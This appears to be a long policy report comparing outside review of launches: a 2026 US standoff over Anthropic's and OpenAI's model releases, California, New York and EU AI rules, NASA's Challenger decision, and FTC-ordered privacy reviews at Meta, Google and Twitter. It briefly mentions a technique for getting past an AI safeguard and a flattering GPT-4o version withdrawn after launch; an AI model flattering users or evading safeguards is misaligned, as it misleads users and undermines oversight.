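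On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

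Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint work. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but by the end of the dispute the government had firm promises of early access, which the executive order had only invited companies to offer.

### Whether access is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Kessler said these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This lets Commerce act fast enough for an emergency, but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake.

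The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep items from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used this regulation to cover every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

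The harder legal problem is that customers never receive Fable itself. They send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

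Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a rival model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States as an export, even though skilled programmers can work backwards from the program to its source code.

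Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the dispute less urgent before the courts had much time to consider it. Even a doubtful legal theory can stop a release for a few weeks, because a company that disobeys while it waits for a judge risks penalties if it loses. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

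### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI began the release the next day with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

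OpenAI had judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Altman said the company had been planning an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls this a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He makes the case at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together they let the president set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. After seeing what had happened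 to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to wait two weeks. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, reached the same conclusion as Conner on the day GPT-5.6 launched.

The disclaimer in the order doesn't refute this argument, because it stops officials from using that section of the order to require a licence but does not limit their powers under export law. A lab that ignored the framework would not break any of its rules but could still receive a letter like Anthropic's. Conner's description fits the events of June and July well. It is less certain that the government would act the same way against a lab that launched without asking, because no lab is known to have tried.

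The arrangement also lacks normal features of a licensing system, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way for the company to appeal. Conner worries that officials could use this freedom to reward friends and punish enemies, and notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at Commerce's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust that the center's findings are purely technical.

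Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on releases, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position in its June statement, which supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

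State and European laws require companies to do more before a release, but only the European rules let authorities take a model off the market.

| Law | Main duty around release | Who enforces it | Can the enforcer stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches | Attorney general | No, only seek fines | In force since January 1, 2026 |
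| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only seek fines | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | The Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

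SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these developers launch a model, they must publish a report summarising how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. No state official has to approve the report. A large developer breaks the law if it launches a model in breach of its own published framework, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which such a company could easily afford. The act's protections for whistleblowers may be a stronger deterrent. California also has separate leverage over OpenAI through a 2025 agreement with the company.

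In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act still has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

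According to the law firm DWT (2025), Trump intended his December 2025 executive order to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI regulation, and states were certain to challenge any concrete steps under it. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply with SB 53.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models that could pose "systemic risk", and it presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be months before launch. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also promise to give the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time they release the model, though in some cases they can take up to 15 business days longer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code,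 xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta has the same duties under the act but must show in another way that it meets them.

A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require better safeguards, restrict the model or order its withdrawal. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commerce took similar action against Anthropic, but the EU's powers are set out in law in advance, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

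### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give a US regulator explicit power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026. Schiff's bill comes closest to ordinary licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. None had become law by early December.

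### How outside review changes the internal decision

Government review means a lab has to have its model nearly finished earlier. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider adding up to 30 days to their release timelines. GPT-5.6 then spent another 12 days with selected partners before the government cleared it. A lab that expected both delays would need a nearly final model 42 days before its public launch. By comparison, OpenAI's preparedness team had about a week with the final GPT-4o. The lab would also have to stop changing the model earlier so that the government's results still applied to the version it released.

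This could give a company's own testers more time, since they can work while the government does. But managers might treat the handover to the government as the new launch date and rush the tests that come before it.

Staff also have to explain the decision in a written report to the AI Office, which may ask for evidence and can fine the company. An executive who accepts a risk in a meeting can leave the background unsaid because everyone present knows it, but the report has to make sense to outsiders. It could also later show what executives knew, which gives them a reason to take a reviewer's objection seriously but gives lawyers a reason to soften the objection before it is written down.

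The government shares the release decision with the company only for some risks. The June order concerns cyber capabilities, so its threshold would not necessarily have caught the problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives can still decide not to launch a model that the government has approved, but a manager who wants to go ahead can now argue that the government has already examined the model and found nothing wrong. Internal reviewers will need to know exactly which tests the government ran, and the results may be classified.

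## NASA's flight readiness reviews and the Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its rocket boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, found that the officials in charge of the launch never heard this advice.

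### How NASA approved a launch

NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at each higher level reviewed what the level below had sent them.

| Level | Who certified or reviewed | In January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors | Joe Kilminster signed for Thiokol |
| III | Project managers at NASA's centres | Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at the Marshall centre in Alabama |
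| II | Shuttle programme manager at the Johnson centre | Arnold Aldrich |
| I | Head of space flight at headquarters | Jesse Moore |

Moore's Flight Readiness Review took place about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team was responsible for the shuttle's readiness during the last 48 hours. It met formally a day before launch, and senior officials encouraged people to report new problems until liftoff.

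NASA also had written launch rules. Mulloy told the Commission that one of them set a minimum air temperature of 31°F. No rule set a minimum temperature for the booster joints. If a serious problem was unresolved, managers could impose a launch constraint, NASA's version of a launch blocker. The constraint stopped flights until someone solved the problem or gave a good reason to think it wouldn't recur.

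Two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, sealed each joint between the boosters' steel segments. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the main ring into a gap within a fraction of a second. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on many earlier flights, but nobody mentioned this in the several inches of paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews.

### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties overnight. The Mission Management Team discussed the danger to water pipes at the launch pad, but not to the O-rings. In Utah, Thiokol's engineers heard the forecast and became worried.

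Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed study, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. and eventually involved 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described a flight in January 1985 when the O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas had blown past the main ring in two joints and left black soot. He explained that cold rubber is harder, so a ring would take longer to seal, and the backup might no longer work by the time the main ring failed. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got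 past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster backed the engineers.

NASA's managers challenged the advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He told the Commission he might also have said that a 53°F limit could ground the shuttle until April. Two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F gave his position some support, but they used a laboratory device, not a real booster joint.

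Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then agreed to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

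The managers reasoned that gas could erode the main ring three times as deeply as the worst case so far without breaking the seal, and that the backup ring would hold if the main one failed. The engineers worried mainly about how fast a cold ring would seal, which a test of a damaged ring at room temperature couldn't show. NASA had already decided in December 1982 that it could not count on the backup ring.

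When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At the launch site, Thiokol's representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the boosters fly outside the conditions they were qualified for.

### What the senior officials didn't know

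Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about bad weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he had no need to report the matter to higher levels because his own level had resolved it without breaking a launch rule. At about 5 a.m. he told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. Lucas was not in the launch approval chain, and he didn't tell anyone who was.

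Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas, and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they hadn't known Thiokol had objected. Thomas said they wouldn't have launched below 53°F if they had known.

That morning Aldrich did hear another warning, about ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, said it couldn't assure NASA that flying was safe. Rockwell's executives thought this meant no. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it hadn't sounded like Rockwell's usual objections. Aldrich took it to mean that Rockwell wouldn't give unqualified approval but wasn't asking him to stop the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and NASA's decision to go ahead questionable, though the ice didn't cause the accident.

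In both discussions NASA was asking contractors to prove that a launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." There was too little evidence about O-rings in freezing weather to prove either case, so the decision would go against whichever side had to supply the proof.

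### The missing flights

Hot gas had damaged the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, on seven earlier flights. The joint temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which looks like a fairly even spread. The Commission found that managers on January 27 had compared only these flights and left out the flights without damage, all of which had taken place at 66°F or above.

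| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The Commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one of them sank, so nobody could inspect their joints. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. This is the number of ways to choose 4 flights from the 7 damaged ones (35), divided by the number of ways to choose 4 from all 23 inspected flights (8,855).

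In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out what the managers could have learned from these records. They estimated that at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, a catastrophic field-joint failure had a probability of at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut this to about 2%. The 13% is uncertain because no shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, but a reviewer didn't need a precise figure to see that the risk was far too high for a crewed flight that could wait for warmer weather.

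The design expert Edward Tufte argued that the engineers had the information they needed but displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* criticises him for blaming them without being sure of his facts. The flight records existed, but the engineers had learned of the cold forecast only about six hours before the main call, and they wrote some of their charts by hand. The Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had fully analysed the records in the months before the launch, when both had time.

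### Schedule pressure or gradual acceptance

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. It also found that NASA planned 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained its resources. On this account, managers knew of a danger and gave in to the schedule. Mason disputed part of this account, testifying that the remarks from Hardy and Mulloy hadn't made much difference to him.

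The sociologist Diane Vaughan also thought at first that NASA had broken its own rules. She was looking for an organisation that had done so, and she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA had seemed a typical case. She changed her mind after reading the original records. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* concludes that the launch was a mistake made by people who were following the rules.

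Her explanation is the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to treat a warning sign as normal. Engineers found unexpected damage, studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. They then compared the next damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which required that gas never touch the rings. Each step was small and had an engineering argument behind it.

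| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of an O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the next top-level review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing and they expected no more than 0.090 |
| January 1985 | Gas past the main rings in cold weather | Accepted it, and gave the top-level review one page that didn't mention temperature |
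| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, and erosion of its backup | Imposed a launch constraint, which Mulloy then waived for each flight |

The margin in 1984 was about 5%. After the April 1985 flight, engineers measured 0.171 inches of erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Managers blamed a weak leak test for that joint and kept flying. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row before Challenger, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew the constraint existed.

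In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though engineers were still trying to fix it. When Rogers asked why, the Thiokol manager Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the closure an error. Because of it, the system no longer prompted anyone to raise the launch constraint at Challenger's review.

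The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people more comfortable with the next risk. Twenty-four flights without a disaster were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the chance of losing a shuttle could still have been about 12% per flight, even if every flight had taken place in the same weather.

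Vaughan also blames what she calls structural secrecy, the way large organisations hide information without anyone intending to. Senior reviewers questioned the booster team's analysis aggressively but depended on that team for the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology reached a similar conclusion in its own investigation, finding that a readiness review couldn't be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project's managers had already accepted.

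She thinks schedule pressure still influenced engineers and managers alike before they consciously weighed anything. Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They sent charts they hadn't reviewed as a group, and NASA's managers found errors in them. She argues that NASA then demanded the kind of numerical proof suited to approving a launch, when it should have accepted expert intuition as a reason to wait.

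Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is harder to accept. The Commission found that NASA's procedures required managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and that Marshall hadn't done so. Aldrich also thought Marshall had gone outside the documented reporting channels on the O-rings. Vaughan argues that the Commission misunderstood NASA's rules. She may be right about the teleconference, where Mulloy could point out that no launch rule covered joint temperature, but her article doesn't specifically address the unreported constraint.

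Gradual acceptance explains why the shuttle was still flying with a faulty joint in 1986, and pressure from a customer better explains why Thiokol's managers changed their minds in half an hour. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If bad managers caused the accident, NASA could replace them, but Vaughan warns that new managers in the same conditions would probably make similar decisions. NASA's own *Implementation of the Recommendations* gave some weight to both accounts, blaming managers' isolation and complacency combined with schedule pressure.

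### What the Columbia inquiry found

NASA replaced many managers and reorganised the shuttle programme after Challenger. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven, after foam fell from the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The investigators concluded that NASA still hadn't fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. This is fairly strong support for Vaughan's warning, although she worked on the investigation and so wasn't an independent judge of her own theory.

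The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that NASA first told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The board found that this "did not reflect reality". Safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools to assess them properly. The right to stop a launch has little effect if the people who hold it don't investigate, or don't expect anyone to back them.

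The board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers, according to the summary published by Spaceflight Now. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have imposed a launch constraint and then waived it himself. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained why, as quoted by Warwick for FlightGlobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also had no confidence that extra vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

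NASA later set up technical authorities with funding and a chain of command separate from the programmes they check. It also adopted a formal dissent procedure. A person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or appeal to higher managers, who must address a written objection. Boisjoly had no such procedure on January 27. He put his case to NASA directly in the first part of the call, but after the private discussion only his managers spoke for Thiokol, and they didn't tell NASA that he still objected.

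### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies can also end up asking doubters to prove that a launch is unsafe. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, but the chief executive can launch without them. A lab could guard against this by treating an unfinished test as a reason to wait, unless a named official waives it in writing. It could also ask each test leader for a plain yes or no, instead of taking silence for agreement, as Reinartz did when he asked a muted, tired group whether anyone objected.

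As at NASA, warnings can be softened as they move up through an AI lab. Thiokol's engineers presented about 14 charts, but by morning Lucas had a signed recommendation to launch and an assurance that there was no problem. OpenAI's directors had a similar difficulty with Sam Altman's assurance about the GPT-4 features, until one of them asked for the documents. Lucas might also have learned more by asking for the engineers' charts.

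NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch the day before because of high winds, so deadlines alone don't explain the decision to launch. A fixed date can still leave too little time for analysis, as it did for OpenAI's testers before the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o.

It is harder to tell whether AI companies are normalising deviance, because a lab that loosens a limit its model has just exceeded may be correcting a bad limit or repeating NASA's mistake. It helps to ask whether the lab would have chosen the new limit before seeing the result. It also helps to compare each model with the original standard as well as with its predecessor, since each model in a series can look acceptable beside the last even if it is slightly worse.

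The comparison is weaker in other ways. NASA's engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and knew what an undamaged ring looked like. AI developers have no agreed unit for deception and dispute how much help with a weapon is too much, so gradual changes in the standard are harder to notice. But a lab can run a model thousands of times before release, which gives it far more evidence than NASA could collect from 24 flights.

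A shuttle crew also couldn't turn back once the boosters had ignited. A lab can often withdraw a model, as OpenAI did within days with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This is a good reason to accept more uncertainty about a modest update than about a shuttle launch. But a lab can't recall published weights or undo harm that users have already suffered.

Competition probably puts more pressure on AI companies than it did on NASA, because a rival's new model can attract their customers within days. NASA's pressure came largely from its promises to Congress and its need for income from satellite launches. Thiokol's position was closer to an AI lab's. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that Thiokol might lose the booster contract to a competitor if it didn't solve the O-ring problem, so competition was also a reason to fix the seals.

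The largest difference is that a public inquiry later showed how the Challenger launch decision was made, and no AI launch has had an inquiry like it. The Commission questioned both the engineers and the managers who had overruled them, and published their charts, the final fax and a list of everyone on the call. Vaughan could then check its conclusions against more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She had begun by believing the managers were guilty of misconduct, and changed her mind largely because of those records.

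## Product reviews ordered by the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, has ordered some technology companies to review their products before launch. Google, Meta and X Corp. (formerly Twitter) have all signed settlements with the agency. Meta's goes furthest, requiring a privacy review before every new or changed product is released.

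These settlements are called consent orders. The FTC investigates a company and drafts a complaint, and the company accepts a list of duties instead of fighting the case, often without admitting wrongdoing. The duties commonly last 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaches its order.

### From Google Buzz to Cambridge Analytica

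In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the FTC, which charged Google with deceiving users and violating its own privacy policies. Google settled, and the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that this was the first settlement in which the FTC required a "Comprehensive Privacy Program". The FTC also required outside audits every two years for 20 years. It made the order final in October 2011 without changing it after public comment, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011). Google's programme had to cover the risks of new products as well as existing ones, but the order didn't prescribe steps for reviewing a launch.

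Facebook (now Meta) accepted a similar order in 2012. The FTC had accused it of promising users that they could limit who saw their information, while still sharing that information with the makers of outside apps. Facebook agreed not to misrepresent how much control users had over their data, as the Justice Department (2019) later told a court.

By then the government was accusing Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. The FTC had opened its investigation after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The government alleged that Facebook had again misled people about their privacy, failed to run an adequate privacy programme, and misrepresented how it would use phone numbers that people gave for security. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge approved the settlement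 in April 2020, and a much more detailed order replaced the one from 2012.

### How Facebook's launch reviews work

The FTC's new order is attached to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). The order requires Facebook staff to assess the privacy risks, the safeguards, and whether users will get enough notice before the company introduces or changes any product, service or practice that uses people's information. Staff must also record whether they approved the plan, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

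If the risk is material, Facebook staff must also write a fuller statement, for example for a completely new product, a product for children, or one that uses health or financial data. The statement must describe what information Facebook will collect, how users will consent, what could go wrong and which safeguards will apply. It must also list any other safeguards staff knew of but didn't use, with the reason for each.

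Compliance officers, including the chief privacy officer for product, run the programme. Every quarter they send the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a report summarising the riskier reviews, with the full statements and a list of all privacy decisions attached. Zuckerberg and the officers then certify to the FTC that the programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed every serious breach they know of. Once a year they make a similar certification about the whole order.

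A privacy committee of independent directors meets at least four times a year. Facebook can't remove a compliance officer unless most of the committee agrees. A separate committee of independent directors controls who sits on the privacy committee, so Zuckerberg alone can't replace members who oppose him.

Facebook also has to hire an outside assessor approved by the privacy committee and the FTC. The assessor reports on the programme every two years, must look for gaps and weaknesses, and may not rely mainly on management's word. The assessor also meets the committee every quarter without any managers present.

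| Who | When they learn of a launch | Power over it under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Before it | Can reject it, but the order doesn't make their rejection binding |
| Chief executive | In a quarterly summary, if the risk was material | None specified beyond the ordinary powers of the job |
| Board's privacy committee | Possibly at a quarterly briefing | None specified |
| Assessor | In a list of decisions, at least 21 days before the committee meets | None, but can report weaknesses |
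| FTC | On request | None in advance, but can seek penalties for a breach |

The order therefore requires a review before release but doesn't give the reviewers a veto. If Facebook launched a product that its reviewers had rejected, it could still be in breach for failing to control a material risk, but the FTC would have to prove the breach after the launch.

### Paid verification at Twitter

The FTC placed Twitter under an order in 2011 after hackers got into its internal systems. The order required a security programme and outside assessments every two years. The government later alleged that, from at least 2013 to 2019, Twitter took phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to protect their accounts and used them to help advertisers reach those people. Twitter disclosed the problem itself in October 2019. The assessments evidently hadn't stopped it, perhaps because they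 focused on protection against hackers and not on the advertising system.

In May 2022 Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a second FTC order, which required a combined privacy and security programme. Elon Musk bought the company on October 27 and launched paid verification on November 9 as part of its Twitter Blue subscription. Lea Kissner, Twitter's former head of information security, testified that Twitter Blue launched so quickly, on Musk's orders, that the usual security and privacy review didn't take place, according to a government court filing reported by Fortune (2023). Another former employee testified that Musk insisted on launching "right now" although the remaining staff were "struggling to keep the service up", according to Newsday.

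The government chose this testimony to support its case for questioning Musk, so it may be one-sided. The order gave Twitter until November 22 to put its new programme in place, so skipping the review on November 9 may not by itself have breached the order. MLex's *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* reports, based on unsealed transcripts, that the FTC asked witnesses about the launch, but no public finding has followed. X says it has never violated the order.

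The loss of staff probably did more lasting damage to the reviews than one rushed launch did. The chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer all resigned on November 9 or 10. According to the testimony in the filing, after the layoffs and departures nobody was responsible for about half of the controls in the security programme or about 37% of those in the privacy programme.

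The outside assessor, the accounting firm EY, had arranged to start work on site in January 2023, but X told EY in December that it didn't have the staff to help. In February X proposed starting on March 15, which EY thought left too little time to examine all the controls. EY also doubted that X would have an executive who could vouch for the programme, and it resigned.

EY's partner on the job, David Roque, also complained about the regulator. He testified that FTC staff had suggested which tests to run and indicated that they expected EY to find deficiencies. X argued that this pressure had ruined the assessor's independence, and asked a federal court to end or change the settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023). The judge didn't decide whether the FTC had behaved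 badly, because the duties came from the FTC's order, which he had no power to change. Pressure from a regulator, as well as from a client, can evidently compromise an assessor's independence.

### The proposal to block Meta's launches

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to run an effective privacy programme and proposed a stricter order. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* alleged that Meta had kept sharing some users' private data with apps they hadn't opened for 90 days, after promising to stop. It also described mistakes in Messenger Kids, a chat app meant to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved. For about a year, the Android version failed to check some of the people children added to group chats.

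The Messenger Kids mistakes happened before the new reviews began, but they show a limit of reviewing products on paper. The design was sound because it required a parent to approve every contact, but the code didn't enforce that rule in group chats. A reviewer who only read a description of the app would have had no reason to object, and someone had to test the group chats to find the problem.

The FTC wanted to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the FTC also wanted to stop Meta from launching any new product or service until an outside assessor confirmed that Meta's privacy programme had no weaknesses. This would have given the assessor power over launches at a very large technology company.

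The power would also have been blunt, because the assessor would have judged the whole programme rather than the product waiting to launch. A weakness in how Meta checked outside apps, for instance, could have held up an unrelated photo feature. Nearly every large programme has some weakness, so an assessor who applied the rule literally might never have let Meta launch anything. More likely, Meta would have pressed the assessor to call each weakness minor.

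Meta called the allegations about its programme "without merit", according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*. Its lawyer told the commissioners at a hearing (FTC, 2024) that they had no authority to rewrite the order this way even if the allegations were true. Meta also sued, arguing that only a court could change the settlement. A judge decided in November 2023 that he couldn't intervene, but an appeals court revived the case in May 2025.

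In April 2026 the government was still defending the FTC's power to reopen the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that on November 12 Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. The block on launches that the FTC proposed three and a half years ago has therefore never taken effect.

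### Automating the reviews

Meta meanwhile planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Under the old system, human assessors had to approve a product before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new one, the team building the product fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review.

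Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. It said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to describe as low-risk.

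Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Allyn and Bond also reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated work and was necessary for a company that wants both speed and quality, as long as people check the system.

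Harbath has a point about the volume of work. The order requires a review of every changed product, however small the change, and a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of harmless changes will probably read a dangerous one less carefully. The weak part of Meta's plan is the questionnaire, because the AI system can assess only what the product team tells it, and a team that hasn't noticed a risk won't mention it. An audit will miss the same risk if the auditors look only at the team's answers.

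The order doesn't require a human reviewer, so an instant decision may well satisfy it. Michel Protti is Meta's chief privacy officer for product, one of the compliance jobs in the order. When the settlement took effect, he promised important changes across the company (Protti, 2020, *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*). In March 2025 he told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams".

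### X's attempt to end its order

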